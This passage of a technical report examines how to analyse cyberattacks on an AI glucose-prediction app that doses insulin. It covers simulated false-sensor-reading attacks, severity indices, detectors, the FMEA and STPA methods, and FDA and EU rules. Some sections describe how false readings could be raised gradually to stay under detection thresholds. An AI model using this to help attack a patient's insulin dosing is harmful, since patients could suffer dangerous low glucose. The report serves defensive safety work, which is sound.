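An invented patient has EGP = 1.3 mg/dL per minute, GEZI = 0.002 per minute and, at the usual pump rate, I = 0.011 per minute. Glucose settles at 1.3 / (0.002 + 0.011) = 100 mg/dL. If false readings make the app double the pump rate, I doubles to 0.022 per minute and glucose eventually settles at 1.3 / (0.002 + 0.022) ≈ 54 mg/dL.

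It takes hours to get there, because insulin has to pass from under the skin into the blood and then take effect. Three more equations in Glucosym describe these delays. With delays of 50 minutes for each of the first two stages and 100 minutes for the third, the invented patient responds like this:

| Pump runs at double rate for | Glucose when the attack ends | Lowest glucose | Time of lowest glucose |
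|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 92 mg/dL | 75 mg/dL | a little over 4 hours after the start |
| 4 hours | 70 mg/dL | 63 mg/dL | about 5½ hours after the start |

Most of the fall in glucose comes after the two-hour attack ends, so a simulation that stopped there would miss it. This calculation leaves out the controller's response once true readings return. A good controller would reduce the insulin at that point, but it couldn't remove the insulin already under the skin.

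The calculation also suggests that an attack that works only through the background rate has to last for hours to endanger a patient who starts at 100. A patient who starts at 65, or whose app also orders correction doses, is in danger much sooner.

### How far to trust a virtual patient

Zhou and colleagues compared their testbed with records from a six-month clinical trial with 168 patients. When given the insulin doses from the trial, the simulators reproduced the patients' glucose fairly well. However, the controllers kept the virtual patients' glucose in the safe range 93.49% and 79.46% of the time, compared with 66.18% for the real patients. Better controllers may explain part of the difference, but real patients also forget meals, exercise without warning and fall ill. A simulator that leaves out such events will probably make an attack look less dangerous than it is.

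Assumptions about the patient's behaviour can have the same effect. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) tests an insulin algorithm on 100 virtual adults in the latest version of UVA-Padova. The virtual adults receive rescue carbohydrates whenever their glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, with a 15-minute wait between treatments. That is sensible for testing an algorithm under ordinary conditions, but during an attack the patient's phone shows a glucose level of 190 mg/dL, and the patient may be asleep. The analyst should run the simulation once with a patient who notices the symptoms and eats, and once with a patient who does nothing.

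Ordinary tests of insulin controllers provide some useful starting points. *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) describes nine stress tests on ten virtual adults, including a test that sets the background insulin 25% too high throughout. The same change would lower the invented patient's glucose from 100 to about 83 mg/dL. These tests cover persistent errors in settings and carbohydrate counts, so an analyst would have to add deliberate attacks.

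### Attack studies in closed loop

The most recent studies of attacks on glucose prediction, from 2025 and 2026, still use recorded data, so a false reading cannot affect the patient's later glucose levels. For attacks on the whole loop, the analyst has to rely on studies that are a few years older.

*KnowSafe* (2023) describes attacks that raise or lower the sensor readings by a fixed amount. The simulations combined three start times, three durations, seven starting glucose levels and 14 attack values, for 882 runs on each of 20 virtual patients, or 17,640 runs in total. Each run simulated 12.5 hours, long enough to include the delayed fall in glucose, and together the runs covered about 25 years of simulated time.

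The start times and durations were random, which suits accidental faults. An attacker would choose the worst combination, so the analyst should report each patient's lowest glucose across the 882 runs as well as the average.

In an earlier study, *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) designed and tested a monitor that checks each command before the pump carries it out. They began with unsafe control actions, as in STPA, and wrote each one as a rule of the form "in this context, never give this command". For example, a rule might forbid extra insulin when glucose is below a threshold and falling. They used simulated faults to find the best thresholds for each patient.

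The monitor prevented the hazard in 54% of cases. But this result does not apply to the Bluetooth attack, because Zhou and colleagues assumed that the monitor's sensor data were correct or protected by another method. A monitor that receives a false reading of 190 would not block the insulin. The monitor could still help against an attacker who tampers with the controller.

None of this work directly answers the company's question, because the controllers in the 2022 testbed, OpenAPS and Basal-Bolus, are not learned components. But the testbed accepts other controllers, so an analyst could connect the LSTM and the company's dose calculation to it, replay the false readings from the 2024 experiment, and record the true glucose for the next 12 hours. The company would have to repeat this after retraining the model. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery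 Systems* (2026) describes a similar check for conventional software, in which a rewritten insulin algorithm had to match its predecessor in simulation.

### Turning a glucose curve into a severity

A simulation produces a glucose curve for each patient, and the analyst must judge how bad each one is. A common measure is *time in range*, the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL, with separate figures for time above and below. An hour at 40 mg/dL counts the same as an hour at 69, even though it is more dangerous.

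*Glucose risk indices* give more weight to extreme values. The usual formula converts a glucose level G into a risk score:

risk = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises faster as glucose falls than as it climbs. It is 10.4 at 65 mg/dL, 22.5 at 50 and 22.4 at 250. The low blood glucose index (LBGI) is the average of the scores for low readings, with all other readings counted as zero. The high blood glucose index (HBGI) does the same for high readings. In the 2021 study, Zhou and colleagues used cut-offs of 5 for the LBGI and 9 for the HBGI.

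Because the LBGI is an average, it depends on the length of the simulation. Suppose a patient spends three hours at 50 mg/dL and the rest at 112 mg/dL. Over 12.5 hours, the LBGI is 22.5 × 3 / 12.5 = 5.4, which is above the cut-off. Over 24 hours, the same three hours of low glucose give an LBGI of 2.8, which is well below the cut-off. The analyst should fix the simulation length in advance and report the lowest glucose alongside the LBGI.

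Analysts often choose the severity class in an FMEA by imagining the worst case. Elnawawy and colleagues did this for the 20 devices in their survey, based on what each device does, and judged that mispredictions by eight of them, including d-Nav, could be fatal. One of their criteria was whether an expert would have time to check the output in an emergency. This is a good way to decide which devices to examine first, but it gives every misprediction by d-Nav the same severity.

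The researchers later tried to score individual mispredictions. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, extended the attack to 12 patients and gave each type of error a severity coefficient:

| Prediction without the attack | Prediction under attack | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 64 |
| Normal | High | 32 |
| Low | Normal | 16 |
| High | Low | 8 |
| High | Normal | 4 |
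| Normal | Low | 2 |

The formula multiplies the coefficient by the square of the difference between the predictions before and after the attack. An attack that moves the prediction from 65 to 195 scores 64 × 130², or about 1.08 million. One that moves it from 100 to 300 scores 32 × 200², or 1.28 million. The formula therefore ranks the second attack as worse. This may or may not be right, since the patient starts from a safer level but receives a larger dose. A closed-loop simulation could show which attack does more harm.

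The researchers had no access to specialists when they chose the coefficients, and they list the choice as a threat to validity. The low score for missed high glucose is questionable because a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets too little insulin for long enough can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

Their newer method reflects clinical harm less closely. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the coefficients with a single weight of 10.78, derived from the data, and multiplies it by the square of the change in the sensor reading. Raising a reading from 65 to 130 therefore scores the same as raising one from 130 to 195, although only the first hides low glucose. *ROAST* describes the score as a proxy that is not clinically calibrated and uses it to choose training data for attack detectors. An analyst should not copy it into an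 FMEA's severity column.

### Results for each patient

Both follow-up studies found large differences between patients and placed the same three of the 12 in a less vulnerable group. Two of these three had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal glucose readings before any attack.

The patient with the lowest ratio was in the more vulnerable group. One detector trained on data from all 12 patients also missed many more false readings for this patient than for a less vulnerable one, because high readings were common in this patient's ordinary data. People whose glucose is hardest to control may therefore be both easier to attack and harder to protect.

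An average over patients would hide a dangerous low in one of them. If an attack brings 11 patients down to 80 mg/dL and one down to 35, the average low is 76, which looks harmless. The analyst should list the results by patient and set the severity according to the worst-affected one. Twelve people are also too few to represent everyone who will use the app, so the simulation should include children, pregnant women and people who need unusually little insulin, if the company intends to sell to them.

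### Dose limits

A dose limit applies between decision and action. For one patient, the glucose system's requirements limited correction insulin to 0.5 units between finger-prick tests. When the model predicts 195 mg/dL, the limit reduces the order from 1.7 units to 0.5.

Half a unit of insulin may still be too much. With a correction factor of 50, it lowers glucose by about 25 mg/dL, which would take a patient from 65 to 40. This estimate is rough, and the body's own release of glucose would probably reduce the drop. But the app could meet the requirement and still harm a patient whose glucose is already low. The analyst can choose the limit by lowering it in the simulation until no virtual patient's glucose falls below a level that the company's doctors consider safe.

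*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) uses a Medtronic system as its example. The controller and the pump in that system are a single device, so a limit set there would be harder for an attacker on the patient's phone to remove. The limit would still have to be low enough, because false sensor readings could reach the controller as before.

### Alarms

A low-glucose alarm helps only if it receives a true reading. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), which proposes a detector for false medical data, distinguishes two aims an attacker might have. In a covert attack, the false readings stay within the alarm limits, so a real emergency goes unnoticed. In a disruptive attack, they set off needless alarms until the staff stop trusting the system. An attacker could combine the two by causing false alarms for a week and then starting the covert attack.

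A separate attack detector has the same problem of trust. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so a detector that wrongly flags, say, 5% of genuine readings would raise about 14 false alarms a day for each patient. Most patients will never be attacked, and many would respond to the false alarms by turning the detector off.

Published detection rates don't make it obvious how often a detector would flag genuine readings. In the 2026 study, Elnawawy and colleagues raised the share of false readings their detectors caught by an average of 16.2% against an attacker who doesn't know the model's internal workings. They trained the improved detectors on equal numbers of genuine and false readings, although real data contain almost no false ones. For several detectors, they also set the alarm threshold so that half of the training readings exceeded it. With that threshold,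 a detector trained only on genuine readings would flag about half of all readings in normal use.

They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector or try to avoid it. This matters because an attacker could stay below a detection threshold by changing the readings gradually. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) treats a change of more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes as a sign of a sensor error, but a rise from 65 to 190 mg/dL over two hours requires a change of only about 5 mg/dL every five minutes.

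### Clinicians as a barrier

The probability for the AND gate that represents a clinician's review is hard to estimate because people may rely too heavily on a computer's advice (*automation bias*) or reject it even when it is right (*algorithm aversion*).

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) includes both among the hazards in an STPA of diagnostic software and links each one to patient harm. The other hazards include unclear explanations and a clinician whose understanding doesn't match the software's output.

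The two biases have opposite effects on a safeguard. In an invented example, clinicians review 1,000 recommended doses, of which 10 are wrong because of false readings. They catch seven of the wrong doses but also reject 2% of the correct ones, which interferes with about 20 good treatments. A warning that makes them more suspicious might lead them to catch nine wrong doses but reject 100 correct ones. An analyst who counts only the errors caught would consider the warning an improvement.

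Hagiwara and colleagues propose showing clinicians several explanations of the same output, each from a different method, and treating disagreement as a sign that the explanations may be unreliable. They tested how consistent the methods were, not whether clinicians make fewer mistakes. Their analysis also excluded data quality and the equipment that collects the data. In the Bluetooth attack, every method might correctly explain that the model predicted high glucose because recent readings were high. The explanations would agree, and the clinician would have no reason to doubt the readings.

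Experience may not help much either. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that doctors use some devices only rarely or in emergencies, and may not have the patient's earlier measurements for comparison. With the glucose system, the patient usually reviews the output, perhaps in the middle of the night.

The company could measure how often clinicians and patients reject recommendations based on false readings by mixing these into a series of recommendations given at a normal working pace. Half the participants could also see a finger-prick result. Without such a test, the analyst should not rely much on the human reviewer to stop an attack.

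### Harm from delayed or missing treatment

A false reading can also hurt a patient by preventing treatment. For example, when a patient lies on a glucose sensor during sleep, the pressure can make it read too low. According to *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, controllers often respond to the false drop by reducing insulin, so the patient's true glucose rises. An attacker could produce the same effect by sending falsely low readings.

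European guidance uses the term *indirect harm* for injuries that result from a medical decision, or the lack of one, based on information from a device. It lists six types: absent, delayed or wrong diagnosis, and absent, delayed or inappropriate treatment. *Knowledge Modelling for Automated Risk Assessment of Cybersecurity and Indirect Patient Harms* (Senior, Carmichael and colleagues, 2025) added these to Spyderisk, a program that traces how a security problem in one part of a system leads to problems in others.

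As a basic rule, the patient gets inappropriate treatment if an attacker corrupts a test result, and no treatment if the result is unavailable. If the result is out of date, the outcome depends on whether the treatment needs current data.

One of their examples is an app that recommends insulin doses from glucose readings and photographs of meals. With the usual protections in place, such as encryption, the program still rated the risk of inappropriate treatment as high. It traced the cause to an attacker's sensor that had connected to the patient's phone in place of the real one, most likely when the patient first paired the phone and sensor in a public place. Encryption alone would not have helped, because the phone would have been exchanging encrypted data with the attacker's sensor. A secure pairing procedure reduced the risk to medium.

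The example also shows how a safeguard can cause harm. If the patient waits for up-to-date instructions before injecting, an old recommendation can no longer cause a wrong dose. But the patient may need the insulin soon after eating, so the program also adds a risk of delayed treatment. It leaves the analyst to choose between the two risks.

Senior and colleagues limit their model to non-emergencies in which a person reviews the result before acting on it. It therefore covers an app that displays a dose but not one that controls the pump directly. The model also doesn't represent glucose levels, so a reading that is wrong by 10 mg/dL and one that is wrong by 130 mg/dL both count as corrupted data and lead to inappropriate treatment.

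The analyst can combine the two approaches by using the list of indirect harms to decide what to simulate. For the glucose system, one simulation should have no attacker, only a safeguard that responds to a false alarm. If the app halves the invented patient's background insulin until someone does a finger-prick test, glucose climbs from 100 towards 173 mg/dL. A few hours of that will do little damage to most people, but if the alarm goes off every night, the patient could spend much of each night with glucose well above normal.

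## What comparisons of the methods have found

Engineers who have applied both FMEA and STPA to the same system have found many of the same hazards with both methods, and some with each that they missed with the other. This evidence is limited because it mostly concerns accidents, and the analysts were often few or already committed to one method.

### One braking system and two analysts

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system. The system scans for obstacles with radar, a camera and motion sensors, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond.

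One researcher had already done the STPA for an earlier study. A colleague with 20 years' experience in industry then did the FMEA from the same documents, without seeing the STPA results. Nobody timed them, but they estimated afterwards that both analyses took about as long. The STPA analyst matched the two lists of hazards, and the FMEA analyst checked the matches and added one:

| Found by | Hazards |
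|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The text of the paper instead gives 13 hazards in common and nine found only by STPA. The figures differ because two of the STPA hazards in the published list of matches are broad enough to cover two FMEA rows each, so 13 FMEA rows match only 11 STPA hazards.

A company that used only STPA would have missed eight of the 30 hazards, and one that used only FMEA would have missed 11. Because only one analyst used each method, the difference of three hazards is very weak evidence of which method is better.

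The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by counting how many animals turn up in two separate catches. The FMEA found 11 of STPA's 22 hazards, or half. If its 19 distinct hazards are also half of all the hazards in the system, the total is 38, eight more than the two analysts found together. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are easy for anyone to spot, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

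Sulaman and colleagues saw almost no difference between STPA and FMEA in finding software errors, although STPA's supporters had claimed that the older methods cannot find them. Software was involved in eight of the 11 hazards that only STPA found and five of the eight that only FMEA found. STPA listed more detailed causes for each hazard, especially delayed or missing messages between components. FMEA ranked the hazards, but STPA has no step for doing so.

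The FMEA also contained a row for false data injection, "attacker is pretending to be a measurement device", but nothing on the STPA list involved an attacker. The FMEA analyst drew on the threat modes of Schmittner and colleagues, while the STPA analyst used the ordinary method instead of STPA-Sec, so this difference doesn't show that FMEA is better at finding attacks. The row is still a published example of an FMEA representing such an attack.

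The row has the weaknesses one would expect from the glucose worksheet. The effect is listed only as the system being "unreliable and potentially unsafe", without tracing the false data to a crash. The row scored 5 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection on the study's five-point scales, giving a risk priority number of 15, when the highest in the table was 80. An occurrence score of 5 would have raised it to 75. Sulaman and colleagues cite this row as a case where the number is misleading.

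### Spacecraft, ships and cars

STPA had done better in earlier comparisons. In one that Sulaman and colleagues describe, STPA found every cause in the official fault tree analysis of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, plus others in its software and design. In another, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans, STPA led to 19 safety requirements that were missing from the two official analyses. However, Sulaman and colleagues note that people who had helped develop STPA took part in the earlier comparisons. A second analysis of any kind also tends to find things the first missed, so a fair test would have had another team repeat the fault tree analysis as well.

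The results for ships and cars are similar but less detailed. Gomola and Utne summarise two studies of autonomous ships that concluded that STPA could cover the most important hazards, and a third that recommended using STPA with FMEA. A study of automatic car brakes tried STPA, FMEA and two other methods and found advantages and disadvantages in each. These studies are cited for general conclusions without hazard counts, so the results don't show how many hazards any method missed. Utne co-wrote one of the ship studies, and the summary appears in a paper that proposes a new version of STPA.

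Researchers don't always count the same thing. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) compares STPA, fault trees and FMEA two at a time, by the number of software safety requirements people derive with each. One hazard can lead to several requirements, so these totals can't be combined with counts of hazards.

### Radiotherapy, where FMEA came first

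Radiotherapy departments have long used FMEA, and some have recently tried STPA on adaptive treatments, in which the machine or the staff adjust the radiation to the patient's anatomy or movement on the day. In a 2016 paper, Pawlicki and others, including Leveson, compared the two methods for radiotherapy. They concluded that both methods produce scenarios for how things go wrong, but that they should not be expected to produce the same ones. They also found STPA helpful for new systems whose failure modes are not yet known.

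Two newer studies used STPA alone: *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) and *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026). They show how much work STPA takes, but because they didn't also use FMEA, they can't show whether STPA finds more.

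| | Foote and colleagues | Hindmarsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | New plan made from a scan at each session | Beam follows the patient's movement |
| Main team | Five physicists (one a trainee) and two treatment planners | Four outside physicists, with two physicists and two radiation therapists from the hospital |
| Control actions | 119 | 21 |
| Unsafe control actions | 496 | 108 |
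| Selected for further work | 239 unsafe control actions | 61 of 595 scenarios |
| Time | One-hour meeting each month for a year, plus several hours per person between meetings | 200 to 250 working hours, estimated for an experienced team |

The first treatment's list is five times as long as the second's because its team divided the work into smaller steps, not because the treatment is five times as dangerous. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing STPA studies directly for this reason, and the same warning applies to judging a method by how many items it lists.

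Both teams had to cut their lists. Hindmarsh and colleagues asked the hospital staff to rate how interesting each scenario was, and the staff gave low ratings to many that existing checks covered. Foote and colleagues set aside any unsafe control action that existing checks would detect, in effect borrowing FMEA's detection score. Either filter could lead a team to overlook an attack. If the glucose app's plausibility check catches most sensor errors, a team might mark "false high reading" as covered and never consider an attacker.

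Ethos, the system Foote and colleagues studied, comes closest to providing a comparison that includes a learned component, because several hospitals have analysed it and published work describes it as driven by artificial intelligence. A team led by Wegener did an FMEA of Ethos and then compared the results with a year of reported safety events. Some of the team's original concerns turned out not to apply, and several failures occurred that the team had not anticipated. Foote and colleagues, by contrast, report seeing no unsafe control action missing from their list in more than 600 treatment sessions.

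This seems to favour STPA only weakly, because Foote and colleagues were still revising their analysis during the first year of treatment and could add what they learned. Six hundred sessions without a surprise are also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of one surprise per 200 sessions. Both hospitals were looking for staff mistakes and equipment faults, not attacks.

### How security experts work in practice

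In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) watched 12 medical device security experts do *threat modelling* (working out what an attacker could do to a system and how to prevent it). Each expert spent up to 30 minutes on each of two invented devices, using any method they liked. The devices were chosen from a surgical robot, a DNA sequencer, and an insulin pump with a glucose sensor, which was much like the glucose system.

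Few of the experts followed one method from start to finish. In 11 of the 24 exercises, the expert switched between approaches. In six, the expert went through the device part by part, and in another six, the expert worked through a particular use, such as a surgeon carrying out an operation. In the remaining one, the expert went through pairs of connected parts.

The experts still had good ideas. One immediately raised weak encryption on the pump's Bluetooth link, and another suggested hardware to keep the pump within a safe limit. But Thompson and colleagues did not see anyone check the finished threat model for gaps. The experts may be more thorough at work, because in the study they were working alone on an imaginary product, without their company's checklists or colleagues.

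Only two of the experts who saw the insulin pump mentioned an attack on many patients at once. One pointed out that someone who broke into the manufacturer's cloud storage could affect every user. The overdose tree for the glucose system also leaves out such attacks, because its top event concerns one patient. An analyst could add a second tree for "many patients receive a dangerous overdose on the same day", in which the prediction server would matter much more than any single Bluetooth link.

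Half of the experts said that companies need to combine their safety and security work, but the group knew of no suitable way to do it. The most experienced expert could not think about safety and security at the same time, and so reviewed a design twice. Another described separate teams that meet at set points but don't necessarily understand each other. In a company like that, the security team may record the Bluetooth flaw and the safety team may record the overdose without anyone connecting the two.

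### What a better comparison would need

Thompson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers assigned each participant one of three threat modelling methods, and the results varied widely even among people using the same method. The differences between Sulaman and colleagues' two lists may therefore be due as much to the two analysts as to the two methods.

The comparisons also generally do not show which hazards were real problems in the finished product. Thompson and colleagues mention a study that used a more useful measure, vulnerabilities in the code. Fourteen student teams each built a secure hub for connected devices, and the teams that did more thorough design and threat modelling wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

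A convincing test on the glucose system would give the same drawing to several teams of three or four people per method, as Sulaman and colleagues suggest for future work. The organisers would plant known attack paths, including one that needs both the phone and the sensor, and record how many each team found and how long it took. They would also include the prediction model, to see which teams traced a false reading all the way to a glucose level. None of the comparisons above does this. Yu and colleagues' trial on a car key did involve attackers, but it compared two versions of STPA-Sec.

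### Which method to use first

Until someone runs such a test, the analyst has to choose on the basis of what each method produces and what the next one needs. This order suits the glucose system:

| Step | What it produces | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the whole system | Devices, links and people | Control structure |
| 2. STPA-Sec | Unsafe commands and attack scenarios | Search for known flaws |
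| 3. Search of vulnerability records | Flaws that make a scenario feasible | Attack steps in the tree |
| 4. Fault tree with attack branches | Flaws that work together, safeguards that fail together | Choice of attacks to simulate |
| 5. Closed-loop simulation | Lowest glucose for each virtual patient | Severity column |
| 6. FMEA worksheet | One row per scenario, with its effect, safeguard and person responsible | Design changes and the next review |

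FMEA comes last because its table works well for recording results but poorly for finding attack paths. A company that already has a hardware FMEA should keep it and use its rows as a source of accidental causes in step 2.

A small firm would struggle to spare 250 hours, about two weeks of full-time work for three people. It can start with the command most likely to kill someone, "App orders insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL", and complete all six steps for it before analyzing any others. In step 4, it can draw the tree without probabilities, because the structure alone shows which flaws combine. It can use a free simulator in step 5, and it should pay a diabetes specialist for a day or two to review the results.

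Teams can save the most time by shortening the list of losses at the start of the analysis. Hindmarsh and colleagues advise limiting it to what is truly unacceptable, because everything later in the analysis grows with it. In Foote and colleagues' study, 61% of the hazard labels were for stress or delay in the workflow and 36% for wrongly delivered radiation. An analysis that began with injuries alone would have been much shorter. But a delay in adaptive radiotherapy can give the patient's organs time to move, so the team should check whether a loss could contribute to an injury before dropping it.

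The firm can also save time by not debating whether an attack deserves an occurrence score of 3 or 4. It should still take the time to do the drawing and the simulation carefully, because no later step makes up for a missing device or an unknown clinical effect.

A large manufacturer can have two groups work separately from the same drawing, one using FMEA and the other STPA-Sec, and compare their lists only at the end. If the lists barely overlap, both groups have probably missed a lot, and a third group should look. Each group needs a safety engineer and a security engineer so that the overdose and the Bluetooth flaw end up in the same scenario. The manufacturer can then use probability ranges in the fault tree and test whether patients notice false readings. After the product has been on the market for a year, the manufacturer should compare the analysis with complaints and incidents,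 as Wegener's team did.

Thompson and colleagues recommend software that lets experts move freely between parts of a system and view it by use case, and that prompts them to consider harm to many patients. A large manufacturer could build these features into its own tools, then add a final check for gaps, a step the experts in the study skipped.

An outside assessor does not have the time or access to repeat the analysis. The assessor can draw a simple control structure from the user manual before reading the company's, because it is hard to notice a missing device after seeing a tidy diagram without it. The assessor should then trace one false reading through every document, from the sensor to the patient's lowest simulated glucose. The assessor should also ask for the scenarios the company dropped and read the reasons for dropping about 20 of them, chosen at random. If the only reason given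 for several is "covered by existing checks", the company should show that those checks work against someone who knows about them.

### Signs of a poor analysis

Some faults are visible within an hour or so, whichever methods the company used:

- **A peripheral has no row.** The manual tells patients to pair a smartwatch with the app, but the watch appears in no worksheet, tree or scenario.
- **A misprediction has no clinical effect.** The last column says "incorrect prediction" or "system potentially unsafe", with no dose, glucose level or duration.
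- **An attack has an occurrence score but no attacker.** The row gives a "2" without the attacker's skills or the date of the estimate.
- **Two safeguards depend on the same data.** The tree treats the plausibility check and the patient as independent, although both rely on the same readings.
- **A data leak leads only to a loss of privacy.** Nobody asked what an attacker could do with the data.
- **The analysis is older than the model.** The company has retrained the model twice since the date on the worksheet.

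Even a long, neatly formatted analysis can have all of these faults. An assessor who finds a fault should check whether it affects the most dangerous command before asking for more paperwork. Leaving a smartwatch out of the analysis matters a great deal if the model uses heart rate to predict glucose, and much less if the app only displays the heart rate.

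## What the safety file must show a regulator

The company must give the FDA its security analysis before selling the glucose app in the United States, and must keep it current afterwards. The *safety file* is the set of records connecting each hazard to a safeguard and each safeguard to a test. Regulators let the company choose between FMEA, fault trees and STPA, but their recommendations limit what it can do with each method, especially when it assigns numbers to attacks.

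### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replaced a June 2025 version on 3 February 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA used a procedure reserved for minor changes and clarifications. The revision aligns the guidance with new quality management rules, which took effect on 2 February and incorporate the international standard ISO 13485.

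The guidance is not binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since 29 March 2023, is binding. It covers any device that contains software, can connect to the Internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect, so the glucose app almost certainly qualifies. The company must submit a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), which lists the product's software components, and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after the sale. It must also provide patches and have processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

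The amount of paperwork depends on the risk. A thermometer with no connections needs little, but the FDA expects much more if the same thermometer is part of a safety-critical control loop. The glucose sensor is in such a loop. Much of the recommended material can come from work the analyst has already done:

| Recommended document | Source for the glucose system |
|---|---|
| Threat model of the whole connected system | System drawing and STPA-Sec scenarios |
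| Security risk assessment, before and after safeguards | Attack rows of the FMEA worksheet |
| Global system view | System drawing, including the cloud and the home network |
| Multi-patient harm view | Fault tree for many overdoses on the same day |
| Update and patch view | New diagram of the path from the company's server to the phone |
| Security use case views | Control loops for ordering insulin and pairing a sensor |
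| SBOM, with the date when support for each component ends | New list from the developers |
| Security test reports | Tests of each requirement |

The multi-patient view makes it harder to overlook an attack on the prediction server, which most experts in Thompson and colleagues' study did not mention for the insulin pump.

### Exploitability instead of probability

The FDA says that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It recommends instead assessing *exploitability*, which is how easily, and by what technical means, someone could exploit a vulnerability.

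The company can still use an FMEA worksheet for attacks. The FDA describes the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable failure mode. But each attack's row should have an exploitability rating instead of an occurrence score, so the company no longer has to choose between a 1 and a 4 without data. If it uses Schmittner and colleagues' scoring, it should leave out the attacker's motivation, which doesn't affect how easy the attack is.

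A fault tree can still show which flaws work together. The company can also estimate that an attempted attack would succeed 25% of the time, if it has evidence for each step. A claim that attacks happen to fewer than one patient in 80,000 is much harder to defend, so the company shouldn't use it to justify leaving a flaw unfixed.

Before selling the product, the company can either assume worst-case exploitability or justify a lower rating for the product's whole life. The FDA expects exploitability to rise over time. If a hired tester can break the Bluetooth link today, more attackers will probably be able to in five years. The FDA also wants companies to design out every flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, a US government list of flaws that attackers already use. An analyst whose search tool keeps only the ten newest records for each technology should check this list separately.

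Ordinary software bugs also need to be reassessed. Suppose the app sometimes counts a reading twice when the Bluetooth connection drops. A safety engineer might accept this because it happens once a month, but an attacker who can interrupt the connection could cause it every five minutes.

### How the standards divide the work

The FDA recommends a safety risk assessment and a separate security risk assessment, with a documented method for transferring risks from the second to the first. Different standards cover the two:

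| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Managing the risk of harm from a medical device |
| AAMI TIR57 | Managing security risk, and connecting that work to ISO 14971 |
| ANSI/AAMI SW96 | Specific requirements for security risk over the product's whole life |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | Security activities while developing and maintaining health software |
| AAMI 34971 | Applying ISO 14971 to machine learning |

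None of them requires or rules out FMEA, fault trees or STPA. ISO 14971 does require the company to consider sequences and combinations of events, both in normal use and after a fault. An FMEA that lists broken parts one at a time is unlikely to meet that requirement on its own. For threat modelling, the FDA lets the company choose a method or combine several, and asks it to explain the choice.

The two assessments need to share scenarios because a safeguard in one can create a hazard in the other. If the app rejects every reading it can't verify, a fault in the verification software could leave a patient's high glucose untreated all night.

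Elnawawy and colleagues criticised the FDA's 2014 security guidance for concentrating on connections to IT networks, which would leave out someone who disturbs a glucose meter with electromagnetic radiation. The current guidance, which replaced it, also covers devices with no network connection, but still treats electromagnetic compatibility as a separate subject from cybersecurity. Such an attack could be missed under both, so the company should decide which team is responsible for deliberate interference.

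### Guidance on learned components is still a draft

In January 2025, the FDA published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what companies should submit for devices that use AI. Mitra and colleagues list the security threats the draft covers, including poisoned training data, stolen models and *model evasion*, in which an attacker alters an input to make the model produce a wrong output. Model evasion is the most similar of these to false data injection.

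The FDA put the final version on the B-list of its device guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents, and appears not to have published it yet. The company can use the draft to anticipate questions a reviewer may ask.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper sets no regulatory expectations, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The glucose model is also not generative. But the paper's idea of stricter scrutiny for devices that act with more autonomy would be relevant here, because an app that orders a dose from a pump acts with more autonomy than one that displays it.

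### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires companies to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also specify the minimum hardware, network and security measures the software needs. If a device is meant to work with other equipment, the whole combination, including the connection, must be safe. The maker of the glucose app therefore can't limit its European safety file to the app.

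The EU's AI Act is more specific about learned components. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure and, where appropriate, to have measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A series of false readings chosen to raise the glucose prediction would be one such input. A medical device with AI generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, and the EU has been revising the timetable, so the company should check the current text of the act for the starting date.

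### Who answers for another company's sensor

The FDA holds manufacturers responsible for identifying security risks in their own devices and in the systems where they expect those devices to operate, and for putting appropriate controls in place. So the app company has to decide what its app does when the sensor, or someone imitating it, sends a false reading, even though the sensor company has to fix the sensor.

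The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay data. The app company should assume the same about a patient's router. The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider adding their own protection to Bluetooth connections in case someone finds a flaw in Bluetooth itself.

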